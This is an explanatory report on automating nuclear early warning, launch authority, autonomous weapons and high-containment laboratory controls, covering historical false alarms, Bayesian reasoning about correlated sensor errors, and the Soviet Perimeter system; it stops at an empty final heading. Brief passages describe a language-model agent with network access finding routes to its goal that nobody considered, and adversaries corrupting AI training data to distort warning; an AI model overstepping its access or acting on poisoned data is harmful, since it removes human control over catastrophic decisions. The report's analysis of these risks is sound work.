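# Automated control of weapons and high-containment laboratories and the risk of catastrophe

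## How weapons and laboratories are controlled, and where automation enters

Automation means that a machine does a step that a person used to do, whether or not the machine uses artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces use it to detect missile launches, sort possible targets and steer drones. High-containment laboratories use it to keep dangerous pathogens inside the building. In both settings, a wrong action could lead to catastrophe, which here means the use of nuclear weapons, a war that escalates to their use, or a pathogen release that starts an epidemic.

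Nuclear weapons are controlled through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of an attack, support the decision to use the weapons and transmit the order. High-containment laboratories work at biosafety levels 3 and 4 (BSL-3 and BSL-4), the two highest, with BSL-4 for the most dangerous pathogens. In these laboratories, a network of controllers called a building automation system runs the ventilation, pressure, doors and alarms.

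Automation in conventional forces is spreading quickly. The Pentagon has more than 300 projects under way that use AI, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an account by the American radio station KJZZ of a review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog. The reviewers surveyed officials on ten of the projects, which covered a wide range of tasks, including identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects, some at an early stage, are too few to show how common such gaps are.

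### Four steps from signal to action

Engineers have a standard way of analysing such systems, set out by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided the work that a machine can take over into four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each step to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so it is rarely useful to ask simply whether a weapon or a building is automated. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes the work left to people and can add new demands on them.

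Barriers along the chain are meant to stop a wrong action. They include a second sensor, a person who must approve, a code that proves an order is genuine, a lock, and an air filter. Barriers help most when they fail for different reasons. Two radars that feed the same faulty program, for example, count as only one check because the program's errors affect the data from both.

Early-warning satellites, radars and software detect missile launches and report them. Machines do all of the sensing and much of the assessment. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based software that identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators, who validate it. At NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, a tool called Pathfinder also merges data from more than 300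 sensors, which used to be kept in separate systems. Political leaders then decide how to respond. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes how command systems gather intelligence for leaders and commanders and carry their instructions to units on land, in the air and under the sea, which must authenticate an order before acting on it. The whole sequence may have to fit into minutes if a state wants the option of launch under attack, which means firing its missiles after the warning but before the incoming warheads land.

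Machines can take over more of the chain in a drone attack. The Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate with one another. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said the operator still decides whether to engage or abort. The drone therefore senses and assesses, a person decides, and the drone acts. The claim that a person decides comes from the manufacturer, and a buyer could operate the same drone differently.

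A high-containment laboratory normally keeps its air pressure below that of the corridor, so that air leaks in rather than out. A sensor measures the difference, and a controller compares it with a set value. The controller then picks a preset response, adjusts the airflow and sounds an alarm, all without human approval. Afterwards, staff make their work safe and leave, and engineers look for the fault.

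| | Sense | Assess | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | Machine | Machine, then people validate | People | People, through machine networks |
| Drone attack with operator approval | Machine | Machine | Person | Machine |
| Laboratory pressure alarm | Machine | Machine | Machine, by preset rule | Machine, then staff respond |

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role in this work refer to a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part once the process is running.

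Definitions of "in the loop" differ on whether a human must select the target. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 definition from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, under which in-the-loop weapons are robots that select targets but deliver force "only with a human command". The definition in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* requires a human operator both to select the target and to authorise the attack. Human approval of a target proposed by a machine meets the first definition but may not meet the second. The Arms Control Association adds that states have no agreed definitions of how they may use AI tools in nuclear operations.

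The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, sorts weapons differently. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, but it may still find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets, time the shot and home in. Just Security matches semi-autonomous weapons roughly to "in the loop", and the directive's "operator-supervised" weapons to "on the loop". The Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they can fire without any action by the operator, who can still interrupt them. It exempts some of them from its senior review, notably those that defend bases and ships against incoming weapons that are too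 fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is unclear in practice. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive leaves open whether the swarm still counts as semi-autonomous if it then hunts for the tanks one by one.

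Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which decisions the loop includes. *Principles into Practice* uses the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile, which flies to a preset region, switches on its own radar, detects the target and works out how to intercept it. A human is in the loop if it means the decision to launch, but not if it means the guidance to the target. The same ambiguity exists in nuclear command, where a leader may make every decision while software has done most of the assessment.

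An observer cannot tell from a weapon's hardware whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s. The Altius can reportedly fly a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but crews are said to run it with an operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on both its capacity to act alone and the choice to let it. An army could therefore move a weapon from one category to another in the middle of a war just by changing orders.

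American policy does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, contrary to a common belief. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made this point about the Pentagon's directive before its 2023 revision, and the revised text still requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Separate commitments cover nuclear weapons. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so these categories may change. Many critics of autonomous weapons prefer the standard of meaningful human control, under which a person must understand and be able to change what a weapon does, not merely approve it. One of their concerns is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

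### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

"Automation" covers at least three kinds of software, and they go wrong in different ways.

Rule-based software follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance. The same input always gives the same output, and a reviewer can trace an alarm back to the line of code that raised it. Mishra and Reiner report that nuclear planners have historically favoured systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, which partly explains why missile warning still relies on rules. Rule-based software handles unforeseen cases poorly, because a rule fires whenever its conditions hold, whatever the cause. For example, a controller that raises an alarm below a certain pressure difference will give the same alarm for a failed fan and an open door unless engineers wrote a rule to distinguish them.

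Machine learning replaces the written rule with a pattern that software extracts from examples. It is much better at tasks for which nobody can write down the rule, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph. Mishra and Reiner list uses around nuclear forces that include watching mobile launchers in satellite images and predicting when equipment will fail. However, the learned behaviour is hard to inspect. A trained model may well give the same output for the same input every time, but engineers have no readable rule from which to predict what it will do with an input unlike its examples. Testing can reduce that uncertainty only where the test data resemble real conditions. There are no real examples of a large nuclear attack to learn from, and Mishra and Reiner note that military training data remain scarce and that robustness against deliberate deception is still an unsolved technical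 problem.

A language model is a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. A language-model agent connects the model to tools, such as databases, programs or the controls of other machines, and lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. The designer supplies the goal and the tools but does not list the agent's steps in advance. A pressure controller can only do what its outputs allow, but an agent with access to a network may find a route to its goal that nobody considered.

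AI agents are also hard to place in the categories above. Just Security describes what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which agents combine incoming data, propose courses of action to commanders and carry out multi-step plans. The Pentagon's categories apply to the weapon, and its directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. An agent that only drafts the plan could therefore shape an attack while every weapon in it was still classified as semi-autonomous. The resulting decision would be AI-assisted, meaning that a person makes it using an assessment or recommendation from an AI system.

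According to Mishra and Reiner, the AI used in nuclear command so far is mostly narrow and does bounded tasks in support of people. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. People would still make the decisions, but they would rely on assessments that involve more software.

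### What a system does when it breaks

A fail-safe system does nothing dangerous when it breaks. The Department of Defense asks for something close to this in its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or request further input from the operator. The department lists many possible causes of failure, including human error, faulty code, jamming, decoys, cyber-attack and situations that nobody anticipated. It also states that reducing failures does not mean never engaging targets. Designers have to accept some risk, because a weapon that never fires, though safe, has no military use.

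A fail-deadly system is built to strike when its controllers are cut off. It is meant to deter an enemy who hopes to escape retaliation by killing the leadership first. The Soviet Union built a system along these lines, called Perimeter. Lindsay's extreme example is the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off its bombs automatically under programmed conditions. A machine that waits for a signal may be unable to tell whether the signal is missing because the government has been destroyed or for another reason, such as a broken cable.

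Fail-deadly designs are one answer to the always/never dilemma, which all nuclear forces face. Nuclear weapons should always launch when ordered and never without proper authorisation (Arceneaux, 2023, *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*). Deterrence requires both because, as Lindsay explains, a threat carries little weight if the weapons may not work, and an opponent has little reason to comply if the weapons might go off anyway.

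Measures that ensure nuclear weapons can always be used when ordered tend to weaken protection against mistaken or unauthorised use, and vice versa. Keeping weapons on constant alert or giving them automatic triggers makes them more likely to go off by mistake, while holding them apart from the command network and covering them in safeguards makes them more likely to be destroyed or disabled before anyone can use them. A state can also ensure its weapons are usable by letting lower-level commanders use them early in a crisis, but Arceneaux argues that this makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side has crossed a recognised red line.

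Automation can partly ease the conflict. Better sensors help separate true warnings from false ones, and better authentication makes orders harder to forge. But Lindsay warns that more sophisticated systems also fail in more complicated ways and give intruders more places to attack.

A laboratory must prevent any release, and nobody will ever need to order one at short notice, so designers can make every fault lead to the same state, in which the laboratory stays sealed. Keeping it sealed still takes some work, because fans need power and people must be able to get out. A false alarm in a laboratory means losing some research, so operators can set the alarm to go off easily. In missile warning, the same setting would be dangerous because a false alarm may prompt a launch, but a less sensitive setting risks missing a real attack.

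### Four ways to catastrophe

Failures in these systems can lead to catastrophe in several ways. One is false information, the most common worry in nuclear history. A sensor or program may report an attack that is not happening, or a gauge may show normal pressure in a room that is leaking. Software may also misinterpret correct information and recommend the wrong course, such as escalating when waiting would be wiser. Finally, a machine may take a wrong action with no person between its decision and the effect, as when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target.

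The remaining way is intrusion, in which a person or software gets into a system without permission. Intrusion can produce any of the other three by feeding in false data, corrupting advice or issuing commands. An intruder may also cause a catastrophe without intending to. Lindsay points out that hackers make mistakes, and that one who only meant to spy could disrupt a system that nobody fully understands. He also stresses that gaining remote access to nuclear command and controlling it covertly is extremely difficult.

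Each barrier works better against some of these failures than others. Requiring a person to authorise each attack can block a machine's own wrong action, but it protects much less against false information, because the person sees the same false information on the screen.

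## False alarms in nuclear early warning

Early-warning systems have falsely reported nuclear attacks many times since 1960. The American cases are the best documented, because the US government has declassified many of the records. People caught the error each time, usually by checking data that had not passed through the faulty equipment.

### From launch to the president

The American warning system uses two kinds of sensor, as Senators Hart and Goldwater explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile. The two respond to different physical effects, so something that misleads one, such as a hot spot on the ground, should not mislead the other. Specialists call this check dual phenomenology. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of nuclear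 command for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Pentagon guidance that calls for two independent sources "using different physical principles".

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia. Cold War satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers with commentary. Radar confirmation therefore arrives when about half the time has gone. For missiles from submarines off the coast, one early radar system gave only three to seven minutes. Hays gives similar figures for today, with 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons.

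In 1980 officers assessed the warning data at four command posts: NORAD's, the Pentagon's main command centre, its alternate site, and that of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. They conferred in up to three stages, each involving more senior people.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection | Satellites detect the heat of the launch | 25 to 30 minutes before an intercontinental missile lands |
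| Radar detection | Radars track the missile | About 15 minutes before it lands |
| Missile display conference | Duty officers compare data, and NORAD's commander judges whether there is a threat | Officers rejected the June 1980 alarm within minutes |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers join, and forces take precautions | Satellite data refuted the November 1979 alarm after about six minutes |
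| Missile attack conference | The president joins and hears the assessment | Three to seven minutes for the president to decide |

The last figure comes from an account of the 1979 alarm by Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary.

Most alarms go no further than the first conference. Satellite data are compared with the heat signatures of earlier Soviet missiles, which other events in the atmosphere or on the ground can resemble. Between January 1979 and June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences, about seven a day, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and the United States had never held a missile attack conference.

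The number of false alarms therefore depends on where one starts counting. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, national security adviser Brzezinski (1978) told President Carter that there had been only seven since 1960, and that NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them.

### Attacks that existed only in the computers

On 9 November 1979, screens at all four command posts falsely showed a huge Soviet missile attack. It had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Missile crews went on higher alert and bomber crews went to their planes. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

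The attack was a simulation. NORAD was using it to test software when the test data entered the live warning system. Press reports blamed an employee for loading the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. Nobody worked out exactly how the data had entered the live system, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged his staff could not reproduce the failure.

Officers rejected the warning because satellites and radars had detected no launches. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, this took six minutes, about as long as a president might have to decide. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* gave the official version for NATO allies, which was that staff recognised the test data as false "almost immediately".

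It is less clear who heard about the alarm. In Gates's account, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. But Odom's notes from the time, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether this call took place, and Brzezinski may have confused two alarms. The number of missiles is also uncertain, since the National Security Archive elsewhere puts it at 1,400. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time.

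NORAD responded by building a site for testing software away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog.

A 46-cent chip caused the next serious false alarm. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews started their engines anyway, because the duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of attack. The command's screen cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screen showed missiles from submarines.

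The chip was in a device that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to test the lines, with zeros for the number of attacking missiles. The faulty chip randomly changed some zeros to 2s. The computer that analysed the sensor data was working properly, but NORAD had no display of the outgoing messages.

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers dismissed the alarm within minutes. The sensors showed no launches, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the apparent attack differed from one command post to another. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

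The alarm recurred on 6 June, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and bomber crews started their engines again. GAO lists this as another threat assessment conference. A White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts it below that level, and Hart and Goldwater leave it off their list. Investigators later blamed a chip, but there is some doubt about this because Defence Secretary Harold Brown had told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests.

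NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, and added a screen showing its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors before alerting crews. The repairs after the 1979 and 1980 alarms cost more than $16 million, according to GAO (1985).

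Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data at every step and only people could order a response. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". No evidence has emerged that anyone proposed a launch in June 1980. But Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that similar errors could have gone further during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. This objection is strong because the officers relied on sensors that showed no launches, and a Soviet test that night would have given them real launches to explain.

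The precautions could also have alarmed the Soviet Union. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own on alert too, and an official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Hart and Goldwater worried instead that staff busy tracing false data might not recognise a real attack that followed it.

### Alarms that began with a real signal

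Other false alarms began when a sensor detected a real object. In 1960, a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. In October 1979, a radar meant to detect submarine-launched missiles picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a launch and an impact.

The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that five missiles were too few for a first strike, that he did not trust the new system and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds and the satellite's sensors registered it as the heat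 of missile launches.

Much of this story rests on interviews that Petrov gave years later. His part in preventing a war is disputed, because he could not launch anything himself and other officers would have assessed his report. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country would have decided to use nuclear weapons based on data from a single system. That may have been the rule, but Soviet leaders might not have followed it if they had received a confident report of an attack and had only minutes to act.

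On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Its path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the crews. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose staff activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Analysts still disagree about whether Russian commanders took the threat seriously, and Russia has not published records that would settle it.

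A second kind of sensor can help identify false alarms caused by sunlight on clouds, but it is much less useful when the rocket is real, because both sensors may correctly detect it. The Americans had also faced this problem in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) reported to Brzezinski that the possible impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Nothing had malfunctioned, but the officers still had to work out where the missile was going and why someone had fired it.

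### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change an estimate of the chance of attack. In its simplest form:

Odds of attack after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is not)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds of an attack in some short period are 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects a real attack 99% of the time and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of periods without one. An alarm is therefore 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, times as likely during an attack as without one. Multiplying the prior odds by 990 gives odds of about 0.0099, so the probability that an alarm signals a real attack is about 1%.

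So an apparently excellent sensor is wrong about 99 times out of 100 when it reports an attack. In 100 million such periods there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms, because so many periods pass without an attack.

A second sensor with the same accuracy, whose errors are independent of the first, would confirm about 980 of the 990 real alarms but only about 100 of the 100,000 false ones. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is therefore 980 in 1,080, or about 91%.

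This only works if the errors are independent. If 10% of the first sensor's false alarms also appear on the second, there will be 10,000 false double alarms instead of 100, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to 980 in 10,980, or about 9%. Even if the sensors share only 1% of the false alarms, the chance falls to about 50%.

| Alarm | Real attacks reported | False attacks reported | Chance the attack is real |
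|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 100,000 | About 1% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 980 | 100 | About 91% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 980 | 1,000 | About 50% |
| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | 980 | 10,000 | About 9% |

Separate warnings can be wrong at the same time if one faulty program handles data from both sensors, or if the warnings rely on the same data. In November 1979, displays at four command posts showed the same attack because all four had received the same test data. Their agreement added no evidence that the attack was real, though it looked like strong confirmation.

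In 1980 the satellites and the newer coastal radars sent data directly to each command post as well as to NORAD, so officers could compare NORAD's version with the original. Data from the other sensors, including the northern radars that track intercontinental missiles, went only to NORAD, so the other command posts could not check NORAD's version of it.

The chance that an alarm is real depends as much on the prior odds of an attack as on the sensors. If a crisis raises those odds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance that a single alarm from the same sensor is real rises from 1% to about 50%. It is reasonable for officers to take alarms more seriously in a crisis, but doing so also makes false alarms more dangerous. Nobody knows the true odds, though models of accidental nuclear war try to estimate them.

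Waiting for a second sensor also has drawbacks, since it takes time and may leave a few real attacks unconfirmed. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argued that these drawbacks led to weaker safeguards. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, confirmation that an attack was under way became less of a requirement once American war plans included launch under attack in the late 1970s.

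### What AI could change

AI could combine more data in less time, giving people more time to think. NORAD's Pathfinder already does some of this, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for tools that would find connections analysts might miss. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warnings clearer, which would allow longer conferences with more decision-makers.

Automation could also reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses speed, shape and altitude to assess whether an object is a missile. Other tools could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. The first tool might have caught the false alarm caused by a falling rocket body in October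 1979, and the second might have caught the one caused by sunlight in 1983. The third might have caught the random 2s in June 1980 if it had monitored NORAD's outgoing messages.

It isn't clear that any of them would have caught the false attack of November 1979. Its designers had made it resemble a real attack, so a program looking for the pattern of one might well have rated it as credible. It was found to be false because the sensor data showed no launches.

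The lack of real attacks to learn from is a more basic problem. In the late 1980s the American warning centre received data on up to 600 launches a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*. A model can therefore learn what a missile looks like, but not how a large attack differs from a test. Agahi similarly argues that deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military knowledge that the system may not have. The useful fact about the 1995 research rocket, for example, was in a message from Norway and could not have been found in radar data.

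Simulated attacks can fill part of the gap, but then the model learns its designers' idea of an attack. False alarms also tend to have new causes. Engineers can train a model on moon echoes and reflections from clouds once they know about them, but it may still give a confident answer to the next strange input. A person can do the same, but Petrov had reasons to doubt the system and could report those doubts.

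An opponent could also create unfamiliar inputs on purpose. Hays's scenario of a future war begins with cyber-attacks, including attempts to corrupt AI training data. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), retired US general Shanahan warns of faked recordings of leaders and of disinformation meant to distort warning indicators. The false material could affect the assessment without anyone breaking into the warning system.

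Shanahan worries most about false confidence. He accepts that AI could improve early warning, but he expects small errors to pass from one system to the next and grow. Automation bias would make people less likely to notice these errors. Much of the AI may also be outside the nuclear system, in intelligence analysis or ordinary military networks, so leaders would not know it had shaped what they were reading. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

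The earlier example shows how false confidence could arise even if the technology works. Suppose AI cuts each sensor's false alarms by 90%, but because the same model processes data from both sensors, 10% of the remaining false alarms appear on both. In 100 million periods, the pair would report about 1,000 false attacks and 980 real ones, so a double alarm would be real about half the time. With the worse sensors and independent errors, the figure was 91%. Each sensor would have improved, but agreement between them would be much weaker evidence of an attack. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the military can measure the real overlap. The example suggests, however, that testing each sensor separately could miss the most important change, which is that the sensors now share errors.

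It is unclear how much AI nuclear states already use in their command systems. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems, whereas Mishra and Reiner describe several AI tools already in use there, partly because they count rule-based software as AI. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continued on the cybersecurity of nuclear networks. They also welcomed, as a first step, China's public agreement with the United States in 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

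Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that planners should have AI models of Chinese decision-making to estimate China's response to a given strike. In his made-up example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan, and the model gives a 68% chance of conventional attacks on American bases and a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. He wants commanders to treat such estimates as one input and insists that humans must choose the action. He says it would be irresponsible not to use the models if they predict better than people.

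That is a fair standard, but it would be very hard to test. No two nuclear powers have fought a war of this kind, so there is no record to check the 2% against. Peters does not propose using such models in early warning, but their output could still affect it. A forecast that an attack was likely would raise the starting odds in Bayes' rule, making the same alarm look much more convincing. AI outside the warning system could influence a nuclear decision in this way, among others, as Shanahan fears.

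Hays argues for putting resilience ahead of speed. He warns that faster processing could lead people to act before other sensors have corroborated the first reports, and he rates threat assessment by opaque or unverified models as high risk when it drives a decision to launch on warning. Newer satellite networks make the problem harder because they mix military and commercial sensors of uneven quality, some of which lack the strict certification that nuclear systems normally need. He asks how much weight such data should have when a signal from the main warning satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. AI would be safer in this role if raw data from at least two kinds of sensor still reached each command post by a route that bypassed the AI.

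## Launch orders and automatic retaliation

When leaders believe an attack is under way, an order to use nuclear weapons must pass through people, codes and locks before a warhead can explode. Most of these barriers test whether the order is genuine, not whether the attack is real, so a president who believes a false alarm can send an order that passes every check.

### From the president to the warhead

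In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president would first join an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior officers, who would describe the attack and explain the options. A military aide carries a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president could choose one of them or, if time allowed, ask Strategic Command for an alternative. He would then use codes from a personal card to prove his identity to officers at the Pentagon, and send the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which would prepare the weapons. According to another edition of the briefing (Congressional Research Service, 2024), the defence secretary might confirm that the order came from the president, but an officer in the Pentagon's command centre could do so instead.

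Neither Congress nor the armed forces can overrule the president on a launch. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about an order's legality would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to launch under attack would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

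Crews at the missiles, bombers and submarines must then authenticate the order and act on it. No officer can launch a missile alone. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook, sets a similar two-person rule for access to a weapon. At least two certified people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. U.S. Air Force doctrine adds personnel screening and permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon from arming or firing until someone enters an authorised code.

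The last barriers are inside the warhead. A shield isolates the parts needed for a detonation from outside electricity, and two independent switches, called stronglinks, control whether electricity can pass through it. One opens only on a unique signal that shows human intent, which a person has to enter because the weapon cannot store it. The other opens only when the warhead senses the flight path it was designed for. Engineers also include weaklinks, parts that fail early in a fire or crash and leave the weapon unable to detonate. The department limits the chance of a premature detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. These limits do not cover mistaken orders that crews carry out correctly.

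| Barrier | Kind | What it guards against | What a machine would have to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's decision | Human | Use that the president has not chosen | The judgement that an attack is real and needs a response |
| Identity codes and authenticated messages | Software, checked by people | Forged orders | The president's proof of identity |
| Crews working together | Human | One person acting alone or in error | The crews' checks and actions |
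| Permissive action links | Mechanical, opened by a code | Arming without authority | The person who enters the code |
| Stronglinks and weaklinks | Mechanical | Detonation in an accident | The person who enters the intent signal |

Machines already transmit launch orders. To launch by itself, a machine would also need standing authority to give the order, and engineers would have to redesign several barriers built around a person. A government could automate much less than this and still remove the most important human judgement, the decision to order a launch, by giving software the authority to issue orders. Keeping human crews would not make up for this, because they would receive a genuine order with valid codes and have no more reason to question it than one from the president.

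### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went furthest towards automating that first step, with a fail-deadly system called Perimeter, often known as the "dead hand". According to Blair (2014), American presidents had prepared for the loss of the leadership by giving senior and mid-ranking commanders conditional authority to launch. Soviet leaders found such delegation unacceptable in a centralised political system, so they dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter.

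The fullest descriptions of the system come from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) and from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces who spoke to Wired magazine. In these accounts, senior leaders must first switch the system on, which they would do only in a crisis. It then monitors sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If it detects explosions and the links have failed, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can then fire rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but decided against it.

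Other descriptions of Perimeter leave out some of these conditions. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin write that the system, once activated, treats the loss of contact itself as a sign that the leadership has been destroyed. They do not mention sensors for explosions. Blair calls it an apparatus that "automated retaliation", and The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that it would trigger missile launches automatically. RAND, the American research organisation, defines it as a system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, which would be true with or without a crew in the bunker.

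Sources also disagree about when Perimeter entered service. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which draws on the Wired interview, gives 1985, while Lowther and McGiffin wrote in 2019 that it was the late 1980s. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it. President Putin told officials in 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command systems, but such a general instruction is weak evidence about Perimeter.

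It is reasonably well established that Perimeter exists, that leaders have to activate it, and that its purpose is to retaliate after they lose control of their forces. The evidence for the crew is thinner because it comes from a few former insiders, and Russia has published nothing that would settle the matter. If the crew exists, Perimeter is more like the American solution than its nickname suggests, because Soviet leaders would have delegated the decision to retaliate to officers in a bunker, with a machine determining when the delegation took effect.

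### The proposal for an American dead hand

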